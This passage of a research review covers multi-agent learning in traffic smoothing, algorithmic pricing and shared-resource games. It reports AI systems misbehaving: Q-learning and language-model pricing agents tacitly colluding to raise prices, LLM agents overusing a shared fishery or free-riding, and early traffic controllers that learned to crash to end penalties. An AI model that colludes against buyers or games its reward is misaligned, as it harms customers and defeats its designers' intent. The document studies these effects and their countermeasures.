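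A real fleet would need such a simulator, or some other estimate of the delay each car causes. A marginal-cost toll avoids this by using only the traffic on each road and the rate at which delay there rises with traffic, although in a real city that rate is itself an estimate.

In the selective version, where only the most influential tenth of the fleet had the social reward, those vehicles' journeys were 0.2 per cent longer than before the switch, while the selfish vehicles' journeys were 4.2 per cent shorter. Part of this gap may come from the choice of vehicles, because it shrank to 0.3 percentage points when the researchers picked the tenth at random. Still, an owner who can choose the reward has a reason to leave the social term out and benefit from other people's cars using it. A toll would remove that reason, since all owners would pay for the delay their cars cause on congested roads.

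## Stop-and-go traffic: local controllers and a jam that none intends

Drivers in dense traffic sometimes make each other stop and start, even with no route to choose and no accident, junction or narrow stretch ahead. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and his colleagues deliberately produced such a jam. They spaced 22 drivers around a 230-metre circular track and asked them to drive as steadily as possible at 30 km/h, each at a safe distance from the car in front (Futility Closet, *Traffic Waves*, 2015). Each car had about 10.5 metres of road, including its own length.

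*Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009), a detailed account of the circuit experiments, reports that traffic flowed evenly at first and that a jam appeared after roughly ten minutes. Cars left the front of the jam while others joined the back, so the jam crept backward around the track although no car in it moved backward.

### How a small wobble becomes a jam

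A simple model shows where the jam comes from. Suppose each driver wants to stay T seconds behind the car ahead, so that the right speed for a gap of h metres is h/T. The driver adjusts the actual speed v with a lag of τ seconds:

acceleration = (h/T − v)/τ

If the car ahead slows down a little, this driver brakes late, when the gap is already too short, and has to slow down more than the car ahead did. The next driver then reacts late to a larger slowdown. In this model, slow swings in speed grow from car to car whenever τ is more than half of T.

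With T and τ both at 1 second, a swing that repeats about every nine seconds grows by 15 per cent at each car, so a swing of 1 km/h becomes one of about 20 km/h after 21 cars. If the lag is only 0.4 seconds, every swing shrinks. Swings also die out on an emptier road, where drivers hardly need to adjust to the car ahead.

The jam emerges from the drivers' interactions and is not written into any driver's rule. Nobody gains from the stopping and starting, whereas each driver in Braess's network had a good reason to use the link. The drivers here merely react to what is in front of them, so one might expect that only a car with foresight or a view of the whole road could remove the wave.

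### One controlled car among twenty

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment on a 260-metre track with 21 or 22 cars. One car, just under 5 per cent of the traffic, drove differently once a wave had formed. The researchers told the other drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody else would smooth out the wave.

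The controlled car tried to drive at the average speed of the traffic. When the car ahead sped off, it let a gap open, and when the car ahead braked, it used up the gap instead of braking as well. Stern and colleagues designed the controllers by hand, so there was no training and no reward. They tried three versions:

- FollowerStopper measured its own speed, the gap, and the speed of the car ahead. It held a target speed that the researchers set from outside, unless safety required it to go slower. It used no memory.
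- A trained human driver did much the same with the help of the speedometer.
- The third controller worked out its own target from its average speed over the past 38 seconds, about one lap, so it did need a memory.

| Controller | Variation in speed | Fuel per km | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| Human driver | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
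| 38-second average | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

These figures probably overstate the effect, because they compare the best stretch under control with the stretch just after the wave appeared, and each controller had only one run. But the effect itself is unlikely to be due to chance. In the FollowerStopper run, a wave returned when the researchers raised the target speed from 7.5 to 8 metres per second, faded when they lowered it, and returned when they switched the controller off.

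The memoryless controller did best, though it depended on people who could watch the whole track and find the right speed.

### Learning from three numbers

In *Flow*, Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) removed this dependence by training the controller. Flow is a software framework that connects reinforcement learning to a traffic simulator. In its basic test, one learning car shares a circular track with 21 simulated human drivers. The learning car observes only its own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. Its reward is the average speed of all 22 cars, minus a penalty for strong acceleration.

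Wu and colleagues trained two networks, one with memory and one without. The one without memory had only two layers of three units each. Both networks brought the traffic close to the highest speed at which all the cars could drive evenly, on every track length used in training and on some that were not. On a 260-metre track this speed is 4.82 metres per second, whereas FollowerStopper could prevent waves only up to 4.15. The network with memory got there soonest, but its final speed was hardly any higher. Wu and colleagues report an improvement of at least 40 per cent over all-human traffic.

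A controller with local observations and no memory can therefore remove the wave, at least in simulation, if it is trained on a reward for the whole system. The simulator needs the speeds of all the vehicles to calculate this reward during training. The controller never observes most of those vehicles, and once trained it can drive without that information.

Memory may add so little because the gap between the cars already contains some history. The current gap is the starting gap plus the sum of all later differences between the two cars' speeds, so it gives the controller some information about whether its car has been going faster than the leader. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, observing the last joint action similarly gave the agents some history.

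The controller is reactive but not short-sighted. Wu and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.999 with ten steps per second, which gives a horizon of about 100 seconds. At γ = 0.9 the horizon would be one second, too short to capture the benefit of smoother driving to the cars further back. The simulated humans follow a fixed rule, so the agent has no learning by other drivers to account for.

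### Whose fuel the controller saves

In November 2022 the CIRCLES research consortium tried wave-smoothing on Interstate 24 near Nashville with 100 controlled cars. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the controller's development, which included an informal test of selfish and shared rewards.

The reward for the early versions covered only the controlled car's fuel consumption, with a penalty for strong acceleration. In simulation, some cars crashed because crashing ended the penalties. Most second-version controllers made fuel economy worse, and those that saved fuel for their own car saved none for the traffic as a whole. For the third version, Jang and colleagues also counted the fuel used by the 24 simulated human drivers behind the controlled car. The traffic as a whole then went 20 per cent further on the same fuel, and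 the controlled car went 27 per cent further.

This resembles the effect of shared rewards in Commons Harvest, but the comparison is less direct because the third version also received the recent speeds of the car ahead and had a longer horizon. The controlled car also gained even more than the others, so its interests can't have conflicted much with theirs. The selfish versions may have failed partly because they didn't look far enough ahead to find a way of driving that would have benefited them too.

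### A hundred cars on a motorway

The controller that went on the road was less local than the one in Flow. To make it work with as many types of car as possible, Jang and colleagues no longer gave it the gap or the speed of the car ahead. It adjusted the settings of the car's built-in adaptive cruise control, which kept the distance by itself. Its main inputs were:

- its own speed and the current cruise-control settings;
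- a signal that another car was within about 80 metres ahead;
- target speeds from a central server, which used traffic data about three minutes old;
- a record of its own recent driving that went back about a second.

The reward still included the fuel used by the controlled car and the cars behind it. It also penalised strong acceleration, departures from the server's target speed, and gaps that were too small or too large.

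Most of the energy savings seem to be available to cars that observe only their immediate surroundings. Jang and colleagues report a comparison from a related project, in which a hand-designed controller with live data on traffic further down the road saved 16.6 per cent of energy on average over ten simulated scenarios. A second controller, which learned to imitate the first but had data only on its own car and the one ahead, saved 14.5 per cent. In another simulation, of a motorway in California, 10 per cent of the cars were learners that observed the same three numbers as in Flow, and average fuel consumption over all vehicles fell by 25 per cent.

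The team simulated the controller it deployed in traffic where 4 per cent of cars were controlled. Simulated fuel use per mile fell by about 3 per cent at a bottleneck and by 17 to 23 per cent in a stop-and-go wave. The share of controlled cars was lower on the real motorway, where they accounted for about 1 per cent of the data that 276 roadside cameras recorded.

Traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison with mornings without controlled cars, so Jang and colleagues compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest controlled car. Speeds varied less close behind a controlled car, and vehicles there used less fuel at any given moment. In the slower traffic, a measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 10.2 for vehicles within 300 metres and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 metres behind.

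The reduced spread suggests that the cars dampened waves. The fuel result is weaker evidence, because vehicles close behind a controlled car were also driving more slowly, and slower vehicles tend to burn less fuel per second. The controlled cars may also have been in lanes or places where traffic was already slower and steadier. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), brainai-pro.pages.dev's summary of a blog post by the Berkeley researchers, gives a later estimate of 15 to 20 per cent energy savings around the controlled cars.

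A simpler, hand-designed controller also had some success in the same week. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, report that a single car using it in one of four lanes reduced the swings in speed in the dense traffic around it.

### From the simulator to the road

The motorway controller trained in a simulator with only one lane, where the human drivers all followed the same formula. Real equipment also failed in ways the simulator didn't include. The server that supplied the target speeds went offline for about ten minutes on the Wednesday of the test, and on the Thursday it responded slowly or not at all. Friday was the only day the full fleet of 100 ran without reported problems. Cars also differ, and *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) addresses this by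 varying the weight, engine and tyre grip of the simulated car.

Lane changes also make waves harder to smooth. A wave-smoothing car needs a gap to absorb changes in speed, but on a multi-lane road a gap encourages other drivers to cut in. This uses up the gap, and the lane change can itself set off a new wave. Wu and colleagues found that their memoryless network left the largest gaps of all the controllers they compared. These gaps did no harm on a single-lane track, but they could make the controller less effective on a motorway. Jang and colleagues added cut-ins to their simulator to test for this, and the cruise control in their cars limited the gap setting to about two seconds.

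A controller can also smooth traffic by slowing it down. In simulated free-flowing traffic, the controller trained for low speeds reduced the average speed by more than a quarter, so the team switched to a different controller above 60 miles per hour.

### Agents that chase and block each other

Unintended joint behaviour can arise with only two agents. In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) trained agents separately, then put them together in two small grid worlds, as a factory might combine robots from different suppliers. Each agent lost 1 point per step and gained 50 for reaching a target. Each agent saw only its own position and that of its nearest target, and its network had no memory.

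In the first world, two agents collect coins. One agent starts equally far from two coins, and if it heads for the coin closer to its partner, the partner gets there first. The same happens at each later coin, so the first agent never collects any. In the second world, two agents must pass through the same doorway from opposite sides. Both take the shortest path, arrive at the same moment, and block each other until the episode ends.

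Small changes to what the agents observed solved both problems. In the coin world, Altmann and colleagues made a target count as further away if the other agent was on the path to it. The agents then split the coins between them, which saved at least four steps on average over 20 random layouts. At the doorway, they gave one agent an extra target to visit first, so the two no longer arrived together, but training succeeded in only six of ten runs.

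Altmann and colleagues also tested agents that planned their whole route in advance from a complete map. These agents chased and blocked each other in the same way, because each had planned as if it were alone.

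## Pricing algorithms: far-sighted sellers and worse-off buyers

Customers benefit when competing sellers fail to cooperate, whereas traffic jams and blocked doorways are bad for everyone involved. If two shops keep undercutting each other, both earn less and their customers pay less. When sellers keep prices high without any agreement or communication, economists call this tacit collusion. It usually falls outside competition law, which mostly targets explicit agreements. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning agents would arrive at tacit collusion by themselves.

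### Two Q-learners set prices

Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both set a price at the same time, and the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.92. Sellers choose from 15 price levels that cover this range and a little more on either side.

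Each seller is an independent Q-learner that maximises its own profit with a discount factor of γ = 0.95. It observes both prices from the previous period, so its Q-table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. It sets prices at random at first and explores less over time. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and treated learning as complete when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

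They measure the outcome by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78, one of the more common outcomes. Out of every 100 customers, about 41.4 buy from each seller. Each seller earns 0.78 per sale, or 32.3 from those customers. It would earn 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.7 at the monopoly price, so the profit gain is 10/11.4, or about 0.87.

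The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the learning rates and exploration schedules that Calvano and colleagues tried. It was 0.85 at the settings they examined most closely, and it fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

### Punishment and return

At a price of 1.78, a seller could raise its profit for one period from 32.3 to about 35.5 by cutting its price to 1.60. To see what stops sellers from doing this, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of sellers that had finished learning and forced one to make the most profitable one-period cut, then let it return to its learned strategy.

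The other seller responded by cutting its own price. If both had been charging 1.78, it cut to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. When it was small, both sellers charged even less in the next period, which would be odd if prices were only drifting back to a resting point.

Like tit-for-tat, these strategies respond to the previous round and forgive. Grim trigger never appeared. Calvano and colleagues explain that sellers who are still experimenting would soon set off its permanent punishment by accident.

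High prices largely disappeared when the sellers lost their foresight or their memory. At γ = 0.35, the profit gain was only 0.16, and part of that may come from rounding, since raising the competitive price to the next available level already produces a gain of 0.12. Sellers that couldn't see past prices gained only slightly more than this rounding would explain. Theory predicts both results, because grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price only if γ is above about 0.4, by the condition for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a seller without memory can't punish anyone. However, the gain rose slightly again at even lower values of γ, which doesn't fit the theory. Calvano and colleagues suspect that γ also changes how fast the algorithm learns.

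### Who counts as the group

With memory and foresight, the two sellers earn a collective return close to the maximum. For them, memory and foresight do fix poor collective outcomes, as critics of MARL suggest. But the customers are not agents in the game, and no reward function includes their welfare.

Consumer surplus, the standard measure of buyers' gain from a market, is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay. With this demand formula, it equals 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator for each customer. When both prices rise from 1.47 to 1.78, the consumer surplus of 100 customers falls from about 71.5 to 44.0. The buyers lose 27.5 and the sellers together gain 20.0. The remaining 7.5 is a net loss to buyers and sellers combined, because 11 of the 100 customers no longer buy anything.

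Whether the result is "globally suboptimal" therefore depends on whether the buyers are counted. Learning to avoid competition is a success for the two sellers, but short-sighted or forgetful sellers produce the better result once buyers are included. Giving the sellers a common reward would not help the buyers either, because sellers that maximise their joint profit have an incentive to charge the monopoly price.

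### Objections to the simulations

The sellers learn very slowly. At medium settings they needed about 850,000 periods, which is eight years if each period lasts five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier and that firms could train their software in simulation first. But each seller largely learns a convention with one particular rival. When the researchers paired trained sellers with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

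*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, reports that deep Q-learning seems to learn to collude sooner than tabular Q-learning, although it ends with lower profits. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) finds that deep Q-networks follow a rival's price cuts and generally tolerate its increases. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, describes a study in which learned collusion broke down when the trained policies were moved to a new market. The survey also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

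The results also depend on how the sellers explore and what they learn from each period. According to the same survey, Q-learners that keep exploring enough do not collude. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price the seller set, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites simulations by Asker and colleagues that trace high prices to this feature. If undercutting once went badly, its low estimate stays unchanged until the seller tries it again, even if the rival has changed in the meantime. A seller that also worked out what its other prices would have earned could correct that estimate without undercutting again.

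The most serious objection is that the high prices may be a failure to learn. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments keep prices high, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms have failed to find a profitable price cut. It also proves conditions under which high prices persist after experimentation ends, for any number of firms. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) discusses sellers that reached high prices when their exploration was limited, although they stored too little information to threaten anyone.

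Calvano and colleagues had anticipated this objection. At their main settings, both sellers played a best response to each other in about half of the sessions, and on average a seller's choices cost it only 0.2 per cent of its attainable profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, an audit from October 2026, disputes their interpretation. It confirms that a one-period price cut is unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but finds that the best possible strategy against a trained seller whose learning is switched off would raise profits by 17.5 per cent on average. On this account, the sellers keep prices high because they never try the more profitable strategy.

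The two findings may be compatible. Calvano and colleagues say they calculated the value of each price by solving linear equations, which suggests they checked one price change at a time and assumed the seller then returned to its learned strategy. Away from the usual prices, the learned strategies were further from optimal, losing about 2 per cent on average. Small errors of this kind could add up to a large gain for a rival that changes its whole strategy. If so, the punishments are real but too weak to deter a capable opponent.

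High prices harm buyers whatever strategies or learning methods produce them, an argument that *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes. But the cause affects how long the harm is likely to last. Firms would have a reason to replace software that misses profitable price cuts, whereas sellers that correctly expect retaliation have no reason to change.

### Petrol stations in Germany

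Simulations can't show whether any of this happens in real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looks for evidence at German petrol stations, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations there have to report every price change in real time, which creates a detailed public record and lets rivals monitor each other closely.

Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software, so the researchers inferred it from behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain the method. For each station, the researchers looked for sudden changes in four things:

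- how often it changed its price in a day;
- how quickly it responded to competitors;
- how strongly its price followed shocks to crude oil prices;
- how strongly it followed the local weather.

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers. To correct for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a stand-in for a decision at the brand's headquarters. Headquarters may subsidise the software, but its decision should depend little on conditions at any one station. With this correction, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15 per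 cent.

Stations with no local competitor saw no increase in margins, although better forecasts of demand could have raised them without any effect on competition. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and they were then almost 40 per cent higher than where none did. This pattern is the strongest evidence that the software weakened competition. The estimates have grown with each version of the study. The first draft, listed under Assad's name, gave increases of 9 per cent overall and 28 per cent in two-station markets where both adopted.

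In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. This delay is consistent with algorithms slowly learning not to undercut each other. Where both had adopted, a station also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. The study identifies adopters partly by their quick responses, but that doesn't explain the difference between cuts and increases.

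The researchers don't know how the software works internally, or whether competing stations bought it from the same supplier. A shared supplier could coordinate prices more directly than two independent learners could. The researchers also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands.

### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without a long training period, which removes one of the main objections to the Q-learning experiments. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-4 into almost the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each of two sellers saw the prices, its own sales and its own profits for the last 100 periods, but not the demand formula. Each was told to maximise long-run profit and could leave notes for itself. The instructions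 didn't mention cooperation or retaliation, and the sellers could communicate only through their prices.

Prices rose above the competitive level within runs of only 300 periods. How far they rose depended on harmless-looking wording in the prompts. One prompt repeated that the seller should not undermine profitability, and another mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. The first prompt led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. When sellers with different prompts competed, the one with the second prompt charged less and earned more, so a firm has a reason to choose the more competitive prompt if its rival's prompt stays the same.

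Fish and colleagues also investigated why prices were high. Of the 239 sentences in the sellers' plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. To test whether such statements affected behaviour, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced a seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. This raised prices by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by a similar amount. The researchers also erased the seller's other notes, so the sentence may not account for the whole change, but the opposite effects suggest that its content mattered.

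In February 2026 they repeated the test with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, using the first prompt. The average price was 1.79. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. This is a profit gain of 0.43, about half the Q-learners' gain at a similar average price. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 would have earned much more, so in some runs the sellers must have charged different prices or priced outside the range between the competitive and monopoly prices.

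### Patience and information in language models

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied what the sellers knew and how far ahead they were supposed to look. They used a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters and wrote the discount factor into the prompt, as 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for short-sighted ones. Each row shows the average of ten runs:

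| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |

The first four rows follow the pattern of the Q-learning experiments, in which sellers needed both foresight and a view of their rival's past prices to keep prices high. A difference in ability between sellers mattered little, although they took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one tended to follow.

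Fish and colleagues had found no such effect of patience. They told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and average prices stayed at about 1.69. But a seller with γ = 0.99 also prefers earlier profit, so a seller can follow this instruction without being very short-sighted. The instruction also made the sellers write about price wars more often, perhaps because it drew their attention to the future.

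When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language model with a Q-learner, the two never settled on a stable price within 1,000 periods, and prices ended 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. Adding more patient sellers weakens collusion, but even five don't come close to removing it. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five, and conclude that larger numbers break up collusion. However, these percentages all use the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. By the same demand formula, that price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Prices were therefore about 46 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers (who charged 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three products), 23 per cent with four and 15 per cent with five.

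Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing markets between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language-model firms with lasting memory sold several goods and, without communicating, each came to specialise in different ones. The problem may be worse where agents can communicate. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models used other channels to collude.

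Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three countermeasures on DeepSeek-V3.1. This model also charged more with the first of Fish and colleagues' prompts than with the second. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Subtracting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits, which is again a change to the reward, brought prices with the first prompt close to that level. Adding a competitor that set its prices at random had the largest effect. With either prompt, the language models then charged less than the equilibrium price for a market with such a competitor.

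## Language-model agents sharing a fishery: whether deliberation prevents collapse

Groups of language-model agents can also share a natural resource, which allows a direct test of the claim that agents do badly together because they merely react. Such an agent keeps a written record of earlier rounds, forecasts what may happen and reasons in words before it acts, so it isn't reactive. Unlike the learners in the grid games, it doesn't adjust its network during play, and its objective is a sentence in its instructions instead of a numerical reward.

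Companies are starting to run several of these agents side by side. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents with individually rational objectives can do badly as a group even if one organisation controls them all.

### Five fishermen and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulator carries out all five decisions at once and announces who caught what, and the agents then discuss the result in a group chat. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. The survival rate is the share of runs in which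 the stock lasts for twelve months.

If the lake holds h tons and the agents catch x in total, the stock recovers fully when 2(h − x) ≥ h, so they can take at most h/2. With a full lake this is 50 tons, or 10 tons each. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the catch of 60 leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. A second catch of 60 leaves 20, which double to 40, and in the third month the agents take everything. Their total catch is 160 tons, while 10 tons each for twelve months would have yielded 600.

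Each agent is instructed to optimise its own income over many months. Even a purely selfish agent therefore has good reason to hold back if the others do. If the other four always take 10 tons each, the fifth can either empty the lake for 60 tons now or take 10 tons every month, which is worth 10/(1 − γ) tons at discount factor γ. Restraint is better once γ exceeds 5/6. Taking slightly more than 10 tons is then also worse than taking 10, because each extra ton now means two fewer next month. But if the agent expects the others to empty the lake, leaving fish in the water earns it nothing.

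A group can therefore fail for at least three reasons. The agents may miscalculate how the stock regrows, they may distrust each other, or some may free-ride, taking more in the hope that others will take less to compensate.

### The results of 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the fishery and on two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners pollute a river. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource in 53 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 per cent and GPT-4-turbo with 40 per cent. Most of the others never did, and several used up the resource in the first month of every run.

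When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four most successful models, the agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. These agreements were fragile, however. When the researchers added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit to a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

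Giving each agent one extra sentence helped even more, making the resource last four months longer on average. The sentence stated that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. It was based on universalisation, a form of moral reasoning in which people judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it.

Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models failed because they couldn't simulate the long-term effects of greedy choices on the group. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have had to work out. The agents may have improved because they thought about everyone's behaviour, because they knew the limit, or because they had a common target.

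### Newer models on the commons

Newer models can do well when the resource is plentiful, but they often fail when it is scarce. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of 120 dollars that doubles each round, as in GovSim. GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and two smaller models preserved the pool for twelve rounds in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in two. This game is easier than GovSim because the agents also receive a share of what they leave in the pool. Taking 3 dollars earns an agent 1 point but immediately reduces what it receives from that share by 0.75 points.

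Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, kept GovSim's lake but gave each agent a minimum need of 7 tons a month. An agent that can't meet this need from its catch or savings starves and drops out. The study covered eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. With the normal lake, 72.5 per cent of groups still had at least one agent fishing after twelve months, and in 52.5 per cent of groups no agent had starved.

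In some groups, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Of these groups, 75 per cent finished without starvation, although this difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons.

In a harder version, the lake's capacity gradually shrank to 65 tons. The lake could supply exactly what five agents needed over the whole period, but only if they saved in the early months. With or without laws, 5 per cent of groups finished without starvation.

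Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, studied the same problem with a shared energy reserve. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) each had to maintain their own electricity supply and couldn't communicate. The reserve renews fastest at an intermediate level, so drawing it down too far slows its recovery. All three models preserved the reserve as long as the four copies' combined demand was no higher than the fastest rate of renewal. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, early requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace, and by rounds 5 to 7 the reserve had fallen below the level at which it renews fastest.

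Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the observed depletion with two calculated benchmarks, one in which a planner maximises the value of service for the whole group and one in which each agent maximises only its own. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the reserve lasts in both benchmarks. The observed depletion looks more like the selfish benchmark with a lower γ.

This result supports part of the criticism of MARL, because the agents behaved like short-sighted optimisers even though they could remember and reason. But the evidence is how the fish stock changed over time, which doesn't show why the agents overfished. The stock could have changed in a similar way if the agents had misunderstood how it renews or had expected the others to deplete it.

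Many of the models in these studies are small or fairly old, so the strongest current ones may do better.

### Whether reasoning makes agents less cooperative

If better deliberation prevented collapse, models trained to reason at length before answering should contribute more to a common good. Two studies from 2025 found the opposite. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public goods game with four players. Each player either keeps its points or puts them into a pot, and the game doubles the pot and divides it equally. A contributed point is therefore worth 2 to the group but returns only 0.5 to the contributor. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 single games:

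| Models (without / with reasoning) | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / the same with extended thinking | 99 | 93 |

Most of these pairs differ in more than reasoning because the companies trained the two models separately, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning in GPT-4o alone. It contributed in 96 per cent of games when it answered at once, but in only 33 per cent when it first worked through fifteen steps. GPT-4o wrote these steps itself, and the last one in Li and Shirado's example was to ensure self-interest. The steps may therefore have changed the model's goal as well as how carefully it reasoned.

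Repeated play is a better test of foresight than a single game. By the formula from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanent defection can sustain full contribution here if the chance of another round is at least 1/3. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less in total.

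*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a larger game with seven agents and fifteen rounds. In each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and chooses between two institutions, one of which lets its members reward and punish each other. The game multiplies the contributions within each institution by 1.6 and divides them equally among its members. Four models without special reasoning training contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of their agents was a free-rider, which the paper defines as an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer. Agents running o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, and 69 per cent of them were free-riders.

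The results for o3-mini fit this pattern less neatly. Its average contribution rose with more reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. Yet payoffs were worst at the highest setting, probably because these agents often punished each other. Each punishment takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

By 2026 the gap between models with and without reasoning had largely disappeared, because those without it had stopped cooperating too. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including a public goods game. When the models played only once, five of the six nearly always defected, including two without reasoning. The sixth, the older GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that companies now train all their models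 on reasoning written by earlier models.

Much of the cooperation returned when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round. The average payoff rose from 0.07 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. When the agents could instead sign contracts that moved points between them, it rose to 0.80. Reasoning made little difference to Gemini 3 Flash, the only model tested both with and without it. In the repeated games, the model scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without.

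Reasoning helped in other experiments. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a game in which cooperating is also best for the individual. Reasoning models from the Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 families always cooperated in this game, whereas models without reasoning did not fully understand the task. In the main experiment, the reasoning models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent of the time with extortionate ones.

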